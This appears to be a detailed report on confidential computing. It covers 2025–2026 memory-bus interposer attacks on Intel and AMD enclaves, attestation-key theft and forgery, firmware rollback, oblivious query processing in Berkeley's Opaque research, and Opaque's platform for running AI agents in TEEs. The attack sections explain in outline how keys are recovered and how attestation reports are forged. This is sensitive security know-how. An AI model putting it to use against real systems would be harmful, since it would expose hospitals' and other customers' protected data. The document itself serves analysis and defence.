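Three attacks from 2025 and one from 2026 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. All four assume that the attacker controls the server's software. They differ in what the board does and in whether it works with DDR4 memory, found in older servers, or DDR5, found in current ones.

| Attack | Year | Memory | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
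|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to corrupt or replay it |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, a victim's readable memory and forged measurements |

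The low costs were a surprise because an earlier estimate had put the price of equipment that can watch the memory bus at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes that estimate to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), which Opaque co-founder Raluca Ada Popa co-wrote. The 2020 paper showed that an attacker could learn a program's access pattern from the bus, because the addresses travel unencrypted even when the data is encrypted. The later attacks also recovered or changed the data itself.

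Battering RAM's board behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack, notes that Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for the same team's 2024 BadRAM attack, but Battering RAM gets past them.

WireTap and TEE.fail read encrypted data without changing it. They work because server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one address in the hospital's program holds a patient's HIV status. An attacker who sees the ciphertext there change and later change back knows that the status has returned to its earlier value. If the attacker also learns what one of those ciphertexts stands for, the encryption no longer hides the patient's status.

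Older SGX chips for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel stopped doing this when it raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

TEE.fail used the weakness to steal the key behind Intel's attestation. Each time the chip's software signs something, it picks a secret one-time number, k. To use k quickly, it looks up values in a small table, choosing entries according to the digits of k. The researchers built a dictionary of the encrypted entries and matched the values that the software looked up against it, which revealed k piece by piece. In signature schemes of this kind, the private key then follows from simple algebra:

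private key = (s × k − h) / r, calculated modulo a public number

Here, r and s are the two parts of the signature, and h is the hash of the signed message. The attacker knew all three values and needed only one signature.

With this stolen key, an attacker can impersonate the hospital's cloud machine without using a TEE. The attacker forges a report containing the hospital's nonce, the expected measurement and the attacker's own public key, then signs it with an attestation key that the stolen key certifies. The report passes every check, so the hospital encrypts the key to its patient records with the attacker's public key, and the attacker can decrypt it.

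The forgery extends to GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI software with no protection. This worked because the GPU check depends on the CPU's attestation, which the researchers had forged, and not because of a fault in Nvidia's hardware.

The team also extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. A recent AMD feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but someone who taps the memory bus can still see the encrypted data.

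DDRop instead exploits the fact that TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory but cannot verify that it holds the latest version of the data. The DDRop board discards chosen writes, so the processor reads old data and decrypts it without error. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) attacked TDX by discarding the writes that were supposed to blank a new page of the tables controlling access to memory. Data that the attacker had prepared stayed in place and gave the attacker's virtual machine access to any physical address.

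The researchers used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its readable memory and then restore the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting debug mode. They also overwrote the measurement of their own malicious machine, and Intel's firmware signed the false value. TDX has an optional stronger integrity mode that blocks the attack on the victim but not the forged measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first interposer attack to alter memory on an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read it.

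### Are physical attacks really out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by pointing to their threat models. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that it still considers such attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same response to a report from KU Leuven and other universities.

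Nvidia's position is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* covers the disclosure to the chip makers, but Nvidia could not have fixed the flaw, because it is in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its stated scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor, which AMD patched against in December 2025 as an extra precaution. This suggests that cost and difficulty influence which flaws AMD fixes. AMD could fix that one with firmware, but deterministic encryption is built into the processor. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change it on current chips.

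Asad and colleagues think the attacks support the exclusion, because all of them require possession of the running machine and special equipment. *TEE Anchor* adds that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. For some customers this is a good argument. Suppose the hospital uses an AI company's software on servers that an independent cloud company owns, and mainly wants to stop the AI company from reading its records. The AI company has no staff at the racks, so it would need help from the cloud company or a corrupt technician to carry out such an attack.

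The argument is much weaker if the AI company owns the data centre and wants to prove that even its own staff can't read the records. The company the hospital wants to exclude could then install an interposer at any time. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. A guarantee that depends on the operator not tampering with the memory bus partly undoes that separation. An AI developer whose model runs in a customer's data centre has a similar problem, because the customer could use an interposer to get at the model.

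Even an honest operator may not control all physical access to its servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention contractors, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by police or governments. DDRop takes minutes to install, and the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

Stolen attestation keys also make guards less useful. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate a machine in a well-guarded data centre. If the hospital accepts a report from any genuine chip, it depends on the physical security of every such chip in the world.

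Genuine attestation reports can also mislead customers about where software is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the customer to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks which software is running but not where. Real systems had the flaw, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

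Customers can respond by accepting only chips on an approved list, or by requiring evidence that the machine is in a particular data centre, as *Proof of Cloud* proposes. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to do both. These checks would stop someone from passing off their own server as a cloud machine, but would not prevent the cloud company from attacking the machines it runs. The customer also has to trust whoever vouches for the location.

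### Patches, old versions and revoked keys

Chip makers can repair many software flaws with new firmware. Intel, for example, released updates in 2026 for flaws in the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages its confidential virtual machines. Intel rates the severity of one flaw at 7.0 out of 10, because a privileged attacker could use it to gain further access. But the operator installs the updates, and a malicious operator has reason not to. It could also reinstall an old, vulnerable version after a customer's first check.

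The customer therefore has to require a minimum firmware version in the attestation report, and AMD's advisories list the values to use. For some fixes, AMD also lets the virtual machine confirm through the report that the fix is active. A report from outdated firmware can still have a valid signature, so a hospital that checks only the signature gets no benefit from the patch.

AMD also tries to stop old firmware from lying about its version. Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it calculates a chain:

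seed for version 254 = hash(seed for version 255), and so on down

The chip gives version 5 of the firmware only the seed for version 5, and the firmware derives its signing key from that seed. It can also hash the seed repeatedly to get the seeds for versions 4 and below, but nobody knows how to reverse the hash to get the seed for version 6. An attacker who breaks into version 5 can therefore forge reports for old firmware, which the hospital refuses, but not for version 6, which has the fix.

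Shen and Qin defeated this scheme on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had blocked that code from reading the root seed directly but had not properly write-protected the surrounding settings, so the researchers could still recover it. With the seed, they could forge reports for any version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so raising the minimum version does not stop the forgeries.

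The remaining tool is revocation, in which the chip maker publishes a list of certificates that customers should no longer accept. Each AMD chip has its own seed, so AMD could revoke one compromised chip without affecting the others. But AMD would first have to know which chip was compromised, and a competent thief would not reveal the theft. A cautious customer could instead refuse all Milan processors, or accept only particular ones that it trusts. Identifying compromised machines is also difficult with TEE.fail, because the Intel machines whose keys the researchers stole had the status "UpToDate".

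Patches also arrive slowly. AMD sends its fixes to server makers, who prepare BIOS updates for operators to install. The Hacker News reports that AMD dated its first Mior firmware 12 August 2026 but planned to deliver the accompanying platform firmware only in December, the month after the attack became public. A hospital that insisted on the complete fix in November might have found no AMD machine to use. If it accepted older firmware, it would have had to trust the operator not to use the attack.

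The table applies these results to the hospital's possible attackers. It assumes that the hospital reviews the software and refuses outdated firmware.

| Attacker | What still holds | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI company with no access to the server or a stolen key | Encrypted memory and attestation | Protection from flaws in software the hospital approved |
| Intruder who controls the hypervisor of a fully patched server | Encrypted memory and attestation, barring undiscovered flaws | Secrecy of access patterns, unless the software hides them |
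| Operator who controls the BIOS, before a fix for an attack such as Mior is available | Very little on affected AMD chips | Secrecy of memory and honest measurements |
| Outsider with an attestation key from another machine | Memory of the genuine server | Proof that the hospital is talking to a TEE, unless it also checks the chip or location |
| Operator or technician who can install an interposer | Protection against simply reading memory off the bus | Secrecy of keys and data, and on Intel chips honest attestation |

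## Computing on data without revealing which records are touched

Even an attacker who can't break a TEE's encryption may see which parts of memory a program uses. Opaque grew out of research at Berkeley on hiding this access pattern.

### How encrypted records reveal a diagnosis

Suppose a hospital keeps encrypted patient records in the cloud and wants to count its patients by disease. One machine reads the records and sends each to the machine that counts that disease. TEEs protect the records on every machine and encryption protects them on the network, so an attacker sees only where each record goes. The Berkeley researchers' 2017 conference slides use an example with six patients:

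| Encrypted record | Diagnosis, hidden from the attacker | Destination, visible to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diabetes | Machine A |
| 2 | Diabetes | Machine A |
| 3 | Cancer | Machine B |
| 4 | Diabetes | Machine A |
| 5 | Cancer | Machine B |
| 6 | Diabetes | Machine A |

The attacker knows from public statistics that diabetes is twice as common as cancer. Four records went to machine A and two to machine B, so the attacker can guess that the four patients probably have diabetes and the other two cancer. If the hospital then admits someone the attacker knows, and the new record goes to machine B, the attacker learns that this person probably has cancer. This guess is weak with six records, but with thousands the proportions would match the public statistics more closely.

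Attacks like this have worked on real software. The Next Platform's article about the Berkeley research describes an earlier study in which an attacker who saw only the source and destination of network messages could work out the age group, marital status and birthplace of some people in a census database. Other researchers recovered hundreds of kilobytes of confidential documents by watching which memory pages a spellchecker used.

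In *SODA*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) consider the network the more exposed of the two, because the cloud company and even its other customers may be able to see the traffic without sharing a physical machine with the victim.

### What the 2017 system promised

In *Opaque: An Oblivious and Encrypted Distributed Analytics Platform* (2017), Zheng, Dave and colleagues presented a system that hides which records a computation touches. They built it on Spark SQL, a widely used program for running database queries across many machines, and protected the data with Intel's SGX. Three of the six researchers (Wenting Zheng, Raluca Ada Popa and Ion Stoica) later co-founded the company.

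The slides define obliviousness informally: the computation makes the same memory and network accesses for any input of the same size. Li and colleagues give a formal version:

simulate(public facts) ≈ trace(public facts, data)

A query's trace is everything an attacker can observe while the query runs. The public facts include the query plan, the numbers of input and output rows, the layout of the tables and the number of machines. If a simulator given only these facts can produce a fake trace that nobody can distinguish from the real one, then the real trace reveals nothing else about the data.

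The 2017 system has three modes:

| Mode | Protection | What an attacker can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Encrypts the data and checks the result | Access patterns, data sizes and the query plan |
| Oblivious | Also hides access patterns in memory, on disk and on the network | The query plan and the size of each step's input and output |
| Oblivious pad | Also hides the sizes of intermediate results | The query and the padded size of the final result |

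The sizes that oblivious mode reveals can be sensitive too. If a query selects the patients with cancer, the number of rows in the result is the number of cancer patients. Oblivious pad mode delays the filtering and adds dummy rows until the result reaches a public limit, such as 10,000 rows, but this takes even longer.

### Sorting in a fixed order

The system depends on sorting records without revealing their order. An ordinary sorting program chooses its next step according to what it has found so far, so its access pattern depends on the data. A sorting network fixes the whole list of comparisons in advance. One well-known type, the bitonic network, sorts four patients' ages like this:

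| Round | Positions compared | Ages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 40, 56, 51, 32 |
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 40, 56, 51, 32 |
| 2 | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 40, 32, 51, 56 |
| 3 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 32, 40, 51, 56 |

In the first round, the network puts the smaller age first in the left-hand pair and the larger age first in the right-hand pair. In later rounds, it always puts the smaller age first. The program writes both records back after every comparison, whether or not it swapped them, so someone who sees only the addresses would see the same sequence for any four ages.

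For n records, where n is a power of two, the number of comparisons is

n × log₂n × (log₂n + 1) / 4

This gives 6 comparisons for four records and about 110 million for 2²⁰ (roughly a million) records. An efficient ordinary sort needs about n × log₂n comparisons, or 21 million for 2²⁰ records, so the fixed order requires about five times as many. The difference is much larger for queries that would not normally need a sort. Selecting the patients over 30 from a million records takes a million comparisons if the program reads through the list, but over 100 million if it also has to sort the records.

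Accessing memory in a fixed order would not be enough to stop an attacker with an interposer on the memory bus. Server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the attacker could tell from the ciphertext whether each comparison led to a swap, unless the software also changed the stored data, for example by re-encrypting it with a fresh random value.

A bitonic network works well on one machine, but the 2017 system had to sort data spread across several. It used a method called column sort. According to Li and colleagues, each machine sorts its own records obliviously four times, and between these sorts the machines exchange records in a fixed pattern. The number of rounds stays the same however large the database is, as long as

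r ≥ 2(s − 1)²

where r is the number of records on each machine and s is the number of machines. Five machines need at least 32 records each, and 100 machines need 19,602, which is a small number for a large database. The expensive part is the repeated sorting and moving of the whole dataset.

### Filtering, counting and joining

To select the patients over 30, the system reads every record and marks it 0 to keep or 1 to discard. It then sorts the records by this mark and removes those marked 1 from the end of the list. An attacker learns how many records remain, but not which ones.

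To count patients by disease, the system first sorts the records by disease. In the six-patient example, the first of two machines then holds both cancer records and one diabetes record, and the second holds the other three diabetes records. The first machine passes its diabetes count of one to the second, which adds it to its own three. If each machine sent out only its finished totals, an observer could count the rows to learn how many diseases it had handled. Each machine therefore outputs one row for every record it read, and most of these rows are dummies. A final sort moves the dummies to the end, and the system removes them.

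A join combines rows from two tables, for example to add the name of each patient's disease from a separate list. The system puts both tables together and sorts the rows so that each disease comes just before the patients who have it. It then reads through the sorted rows and copies the disease's name to each patient's row. This works only if each disease appears once in the list, and Li and colleagues point out that the 2017 system couldn't securely handle joins where both tables contain repeated values.

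The query planner reduces the number of sorts. If the hospital wants to count the patients over 30 with each disease, filtering requires a sort by the keep-or-discard mark, and counting then requires a second sort by disease. The planner replaces these with a single sort, by the mark first and then by disease.

The planner also takes into account which tables are secret. Suppose the hospital wants the cheapest medication for each patient. The patient table is sensitive, but the lists of diseases and medications are public. An ordinary planner might first join patients with diseases, because those are the two smallest tables. The result would contain patient data, so the next join, with medications, would also have to be oblivious. The 2017 planner can join the two public lists first, using the ordinary fast method, so that only the final join with the patient table has to be oblivious. Zheng,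 Dave and colleagues report that their planning techniques made queries two to five times faster.

### Checking work spread over many machines

Attestation can show that every machine is running the right program, but a dishonest cloud company could still give that program the wrong data. Spark's scheduler, which assigns tasks to machines, runs outside the TEEs, so the company could, for example, make it leave out a tenth of the patients or reuse the output of an earlier query.

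As The Next Platform explains, the researchers moved the query planner to the customer's side because a malicious cloud that controlled it could make the job run incorrectly. The customer's side of the system produces an encrypted graph of the tasks and gives the job a unique identifier. Each piece of input data also has its own identifier, so the protected programs can check that they have received the pieces the plan calls for. If the final check succeeds, the hospital knows that nobody altered the result. The scheduler can still delay the job or prevent it from running.

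### What the protection cost

The researchers tested a filter, an aggregation (a calculation over groups, such as a count) and a join on a million records, using five SGX machines. In encryption mode, the queries ran between 52% faster and 3.3 times slower than on ordinary Spark SQL. Encryption can't speed up a query, so the gain must have come from other differences between the two programs.

Obliviousness slowed queries much more. Its overhead ranged from 1.6 to 46 times across all the tests, and the slides give 21 to 45 times for the three queries on the cluster. The Next Platform attributes much of this overhead to the hardware. SGX had only 128 megabytes of protected memory at the time, and had to re-encrypt any data that did not fit before moving it to main memory. Newer chips can protect far more memory, so they would probably run the same queries with less overhead.

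The system was still 2,300 times faster than GraphSC, an earlier oblivious system, at running PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. A later system, SODA, sends records to random machines instead of sorting the whole dataset, and adds about 10% padding so that every machine receives the same amount. It filters and aggregates about twice as fast as a version of the Berkeley method. Its joins are 1.1 to 18 times as fast and allow repeated values in both tables. *Jodes* (2025), which presents a more recent design, names Opaque and SODA as the only earlier systems with specialised oblivious joins across several machines.

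According to its release notes, an early public version of the code was an alpha preview that lacked the oblivious mode and the integrity check, the two protections that set the research apart. That version encrypted queries, but its attestation code was unfinished.

### Training on data that nobody will share

The hospital in these examples owns all its data. The problem is harder when several organisations want to train a model together but do not trust each other. Hospitals may each have too few cases of a rare disease to train a useful model alone, but privacy law may prevent them from pooling their records. Ericsson, the telecoms equipment maker, became a research partner because mobile operators have a similar problem. They could predict changes in call rates better by analysing their traffic together, but they are competitors.

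RISELab's answer was MC², short for Multi-party Collaboration and Coopetition (cooperation between competitors). According to its documentation, the open-source project included two tools for training models and Opaque SQL, a version of the 2017 system. The company later built on this work, and TDWI's *Opaque Systems Unveils Its First Multiparty Confidential AI and Analytics Platform* (2022) credits the company's commercial platform to the inventors of MC².

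*Secure collaborative training and inference for XGBoost* (Law, Leung and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the training tools, Secure XGBoost, which was designed to run inside TEEs. XGBoost is a popular program that trains a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In such a system, the hospitals agree on the training program, check by attestation that a TEE is running it, and send the TEE their encrypted records. The TEE trains a model on all the records, and no hospital sees another's.

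Decision trees leak information through their access patterns because a patient's data determines the path through the tree. If the program reads the branch for patients over 60, an observer learns something about the patient's age. Secure XGBoost prevents this with oblivious algorithms. A simple one reads every branch for every patient and keeps only the result that applies.

The Berkeley group also tried secure multi-party computation, which doesn't need trusted hardware. Suppose three hospitals want to count their combined cases of a rare disease, and one of them has 12. It picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 507 and 230, and calculates a third, 275, so that the three add up to 1,012, which leaves 12 after subtracting 1,000. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own counts. Each hospital then publishes the sum of the numbers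 it holds. Adding these three sums and subtracting any whole thousands gives the total.

A single number reveals nothing about the 12 cases, because it is random. But two dishonest hospitals could subtract their own counts from the total to learn the third hospital's count. No method, including TEEs, can prevent this if the participants are meant to see the total. A jointly trained model can also reveal something about its training data, however well the system protects the training.

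Numbers split up like this are easy to add. Multiplying them requires extra messages between the parties, and many other operations require several rounds of messages. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) limits this overhead by training only linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the inputs. It protects an honest participant even if all the others cheat, and trains up to 100,000 times faster than an existing general-purpose framework for secure multi-party computation.

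Hospitals choosing between the two would not need to trust Intel or each other if they used Helen, but they would be limited to linear models, which miss many of the patterns that decision trees can find. *Cerebro*, Helen's successor by Zheng, Deng and colleagues, supports a wider range of machine learning and adds auditing and rules about who receives the results.

### TEEs compared with cryptography

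Fully homomorphic encryption also avoids trusted hardware. The hospital encrypts its data and keeps the key, the cloud computes on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the answer. Most research on running language models this way uses a scheme called CKKS, which allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the cloud has to refresh the ciphertext in a slow step called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) needed 5,890 of these steps to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a small language model.

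Processing has sped up quickly but is still far too slow to be practical. Cerium took 370 seconds to process such a prompt on one Nvidia H100, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 94.5 seconds. The same GPU needs about 0.03 seconds without encryption, so TurboFHE is still roughly 3,000 times slower. Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs brought the time down to 21.6 seconds.

These times cover only reading the prompt. Writing the answer takes another pass through the model for each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) measured 544 seconds per token on H100 GPUs for GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019. For Llama-3-8B, it projects about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token. Its system also chooses each token under encryption so that the customer can stay offline, extra work that TurboFHE's test does not include.

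Secure multi-party computation is also slow for language models. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that protect language models and similar models with cryptography. The largest model that any of them ran with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. The review gives these times per token for four leading systems:

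| System | Method | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, with keys from a third | 23–38 seconds, plus preparation | 115 seconds, plus preparation |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, partly using homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption | 28 minutes for a single query | 4 hours |

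SIGMA's times look best partly because they exclude preparation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a third party would first have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of keys for each query, and sending them over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes. NEXUS gets its published time down to 52 seconds per token only by processing 32 queries together.

These figures are useful only as rough orders of magnitude. Das and colleagues compared the test conditions of all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose results were directly comparable. In addition, 55 of the 62 systems assume that participants will follow the protocol correctly, even if they try to learn each other's secrets. Helen also protects against participants who break the protocol, which is a much stronger guarantee but usually takes more computing resources.

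TEEs slow computation far less than cryptography does. Well-tuned systems lose only a few percent of their throughput, though users may notice a larger delay. Wang and colleagues found that individual requests took about 21–30% longer on an H100.

| | TEEs | Secure multi-party computation | Fully homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the data's owner must trust | The chip makers, the software in the TEE and anyone with physical access to the server | Enough of the other parties not to work together, and usually all of them to follow the protocol | Nobody else for secrecy, but the cloud for a correct answer |
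| Main weakness | Attacks on the chip, and access patterns | Heavy network traffic | Very slow computation |
| Use with large language models | Practical now | Experimental, up to 13 billion parameters | Experimental, around 8 billion parameters |

TEEs are therefore the only practical choice of the three for a company that serves large models. LeMagIT suggests that Anthropic might also use homomorphic encryption, which is plausible for small calculations, such as adding encrypted figures, but not for running Claude.

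Popa reaches a similar conclusion in *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, published in Communications of the ACM, though as a co-founder of Opaque she had an interest in reaching it. Her best evidence comes from databases. Senate, a multi-party system she helped develop, was up to 145 times faster than earlier protocols but could handle only tens of thousands of rows, while Opaque had processed a million rows in 2017.

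Popa's case for the security of TEEs is less convincing. She argues that an attacker would have to get past the cloud company's ordinary defences as well as the chip's, and that customers can assume the company means well. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the company. She was also writing before the cheap interposer attacks of 2025.

Some organisations combine TEEs with cryptography so that an attacker would have to defeat both. The messaging service Signal, working with Popa and her students, protects users' recovery keys with secure multi-party computation and different kinds of TEE in three clouds. This is practical because recovering a key is a small, specialised task. Cryptography alone was too slow and expensive for finding out which of a user's contacts are on Signal, so Signal uses TEEs with oblivious algorithms for that. Popa puts the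 overhead of obliviousness at anything from almost nothing to ten times, depending on the task.

Much of a language model's work is at the low end of that range, because many models multiply by all their weights for every token and so read the same memory whatever the prompt contains. Mixture-of-experts models are one exception, since they use different weights for different tokens. An agent that searches a hospital's database has the same problem as the query in the 2017 slides. The records it opens depend on the question, and encryption alone doesn't hide which ones they are.

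## How Opaque's platform ran AI agents on sensitive data

Opaque's platform handled attestation, keys and policies for companies that wanted to run AI agents in TEEs without building all of this themselves. The best description is in the slides that Rishabh Poddar, Opaque's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented at the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit. The slides are sales material, like most documents about the platform, so they are better evidence of its design than of how well it worked.

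### The parts of the platform

The platform has a data plane, which runs the agents and processes the data, and a separate administration plane, which manages users and customer settings. Only the data plane is labeled "customer-hosted", so Opaque presumably ran the administration plane itself. Contracts or patient records would then stay in the customer's cloud account, but the customer would still depend on Opaque to manage its users.

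The data plane runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. In its FAQ, Opaque offers to install the data plane in a customer's Azure or Google Cloud account, but only on new machines set up for the purpose, not on the customer's existing TEE infrastructure. The slides name most of the parts without describing them, so the table lists their likely functions based on the FAQ and Opaque's product page *Run AI workloads on your most sensitive data*.

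| Part of the data plane | What it does |
|---|---|
| Studio | Lets developers build and test agents |
| Models | Runs language models inside the TEEs |
| Cluster manager | Manages the group of machines that run the agents |
| Verifier | Checks attestation reports against the chip makers' certificates and services |
| Secrets manager | Releases keys to software that has passed attestation |
| Personal-data filter | Removes names, account numbers and similar details from prompts |
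| Confidential MCP | Checks an agent's requests to use tools |
| Audit logger | Keeps signed records of what ran |

Encrypted memory alone would not keep a Kubernetes administrator out, because administrators can normally open a command line inside a running program's container (a package holding the program and the files it needs) and read its data from there. Opaque used Kata Containers, which, according to NVIDIA, wrap the containers in small virtual machines protected by the hardware. In the sample attestation document on the slides, software inside the TEE blocks administrators from opening a command line or reading the logs, and Kubernetes can't override it.

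The same document locks the program's start-up settings and attached storage, and requires all its outgoing traffic to go through a proxy that the platform controls. If anyone changes the configuration after the customer registers it, attestation fails. But the document also enables "console access" without explaining who can use it. A footnote calls the GPU attestation "illustrative", so the sample isn't evidence of a real GPU check.

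### One question from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager at a software company asks an agent which hospitals can cancel their contracts this year, and how much revenue the company would lose. The contracts are in an encrypted database. Opaque's documents suggest that the platform would handle the question roughly like this:

1. Before the agent runs, its developers choose the data and tools it may use. They register a hash of the approved configuration.
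2. The verifier checks the attestation reports from the hardware and compares the agent's software and settings with the registered versions. The agent starts only if they match.
3. The secrets manager releases the database key to the agent's TEE.
4. The manager logs in and sends the question over a connection that ties ordinary web encryption to the TEE's attestation.
5. The agent asks to search the contracts. The platform checks whether this agent may use the database and the search tool.
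6. The TEE decrypts the contracts it needs, and the agent combines the relevant passages with the manager's question to make a prompt.
7. The agent sends the prompt to a language model, which may run inside the TEE or on another company's servers.
8. The platform checks the model's answer against the customer's rules and passes it to the manager. The audit logger signs a record of the run.

Step 4 uses a general type of connection that Sardar's team found could be exploited to divert customers to a compromised machine. It's unclear from Opaque's documents whether its version had this flaw.

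The search in step 5 can also take data outside the TEE. The slides list Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service, as a data source. According to the FAQ, the platform's guarantees do not cover an outside search database, because it is not attested. If the company had already indexed its contracts there, encrypting them again inside the agent's TEE would not hide them from the search service.

Customers can set rules for what data an agent may read, which tools and models it may use, and how its container behaves. They can also add guardrails, which check an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use. These use Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, as Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Systems Secures Auditable Agentic AI Workflows* also reports. According to the FAQ, a customer can check what one agent passes to another in the same workflow, but the platform doesn't enforce policies between agents in different workflows.

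According to the FAQ, the log records who ran the agent, which tools it used and whether a guardrail intervened. It leaves out the prompts, the retrieved contracts and the model's answers. This keeps the contracts from people who read the log, but an investigator couldn't use it to find out what the agent told the manager. On another page, Opaque advertises logs that track "prompts, decisions, and outputs", which seems to conflict with the FAQ's more detailed account.

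### What left the protected environment

The slides list Anthropic and Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, as "trusted services". Both were outside the data plane, and prompts sent to them left the attested environment. The FAQ confirms this and says that data going to an external model is encrypted in transit. The provider has to decrypt the prompt before its model can read it.

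"Trusted" therefore means that the customer has to take the provider's word for what its servers are doing. The slides label some outside connections "TLS w/ policy attestation" (TLS is ordinary web encryption), which may mean that the platform attests its own policies when it connects. The slides contain no evidence that Anthropic or Microsoft attested the servers running their models.

The personal-data filter had to remove anything the customer did not want the provider to see. Opaque's *The Impact of LLMs on Data Privacy*, a leaflet for an earlier product, Opaque Gateway, gives the example of an imaginary investor. The software replaces the investor's name, account number and address with placeholders, then restores the name in the model's answer. The model still receives the value of the investor's portfolio, $1.5 million.

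Contracts are harder to filter. If the software replaces a hospital's name but leaves the price, renewal date and unusual terms, someone who knows the market may be able to identify the hospital. AMD's *From Risk to Resilience* (2026), a white paper promoting Opaque's platform on AMD chips, warns that people can be re-identified from anonymised data.

Much of the sensitive information in a contract isn't personal data. A competitor, for example, would care more about the discount than about who signed the contract. Gateway let customers list extra terms to hide, but the model can't add up the revenue at risk if the filter removes the prices. Ordinary software inside the TEE could do the addition and give the model only placeholders, but the developers would have to design the agent that way.

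The customer can avoid sending prompts to an outside provider by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Opaque's FAQ lists Llama, Mistral and Gemma models that can run inside its TEEs.

| | Claude or Azure OpenAI | Open-weight model inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt is readable | The customer's TEE and the provider's servers | The customer's TEE |
| What attestation can cover | The agent, its policies and the filter | The same parts, plus the model and the software running it |
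| What the filter has to catch | Everything the provider should not see | Nothing, unless the agent uses another outside service |
| Main drawback | The customer relies on the provider's promises | The customer can't use closed models such as Claude |

Opaque also promised that customers would not need to mask or redact their data. That promise makes sense for a model inside the TEE, but not for a sensitive prompt sent to an outside provider. The FAQ's claim that data remains "inaccessible to the model" during a search is overstated, because a model has to read text to answer questions about it.

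A commercial AI developer can also run its own model inside a TEE. *Security Model*, by the AI company Cohere, describes a service that does this and lists Cohere among the parties the customer does not have to trust. The slides describe no such arrangement for Claude.

### Studio and the technology from Abu Dhabi

Opaque launched Studio in October 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque introduces confidential AI platform with end-to-end privacy and compliance guarantees* (2025), Opaque built it on LangGraph, an open-source framework for AI agents. Developers can arrange an agent's steps on a visual canvas, attach policies and test the result without real data. They can also import agents built elsewhere. Studio makes agents easier to build, but the security guarantees come from the separate software that runs the agents in TEEs.

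The technology Opaque bought from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in May 2026 had two purposes. The first was to train models on private data using secure multi-party computation and fully homomorphic encryption. Opaque's TEEs could already protect training data, but some organisations may not want to send their records to a shared TEE.

*Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI* (Aaraj, Mateu and Sucasas, 2025) describes an approach from TII that would suit hospitals. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. Those changes can still reveal something about the patients, so the hospitals combine them under cryptographic protection. This needs far less encrypted computation than training a whole model under encryption. Opaque has not said which systems it bought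 from TII, so they may not include this approach.

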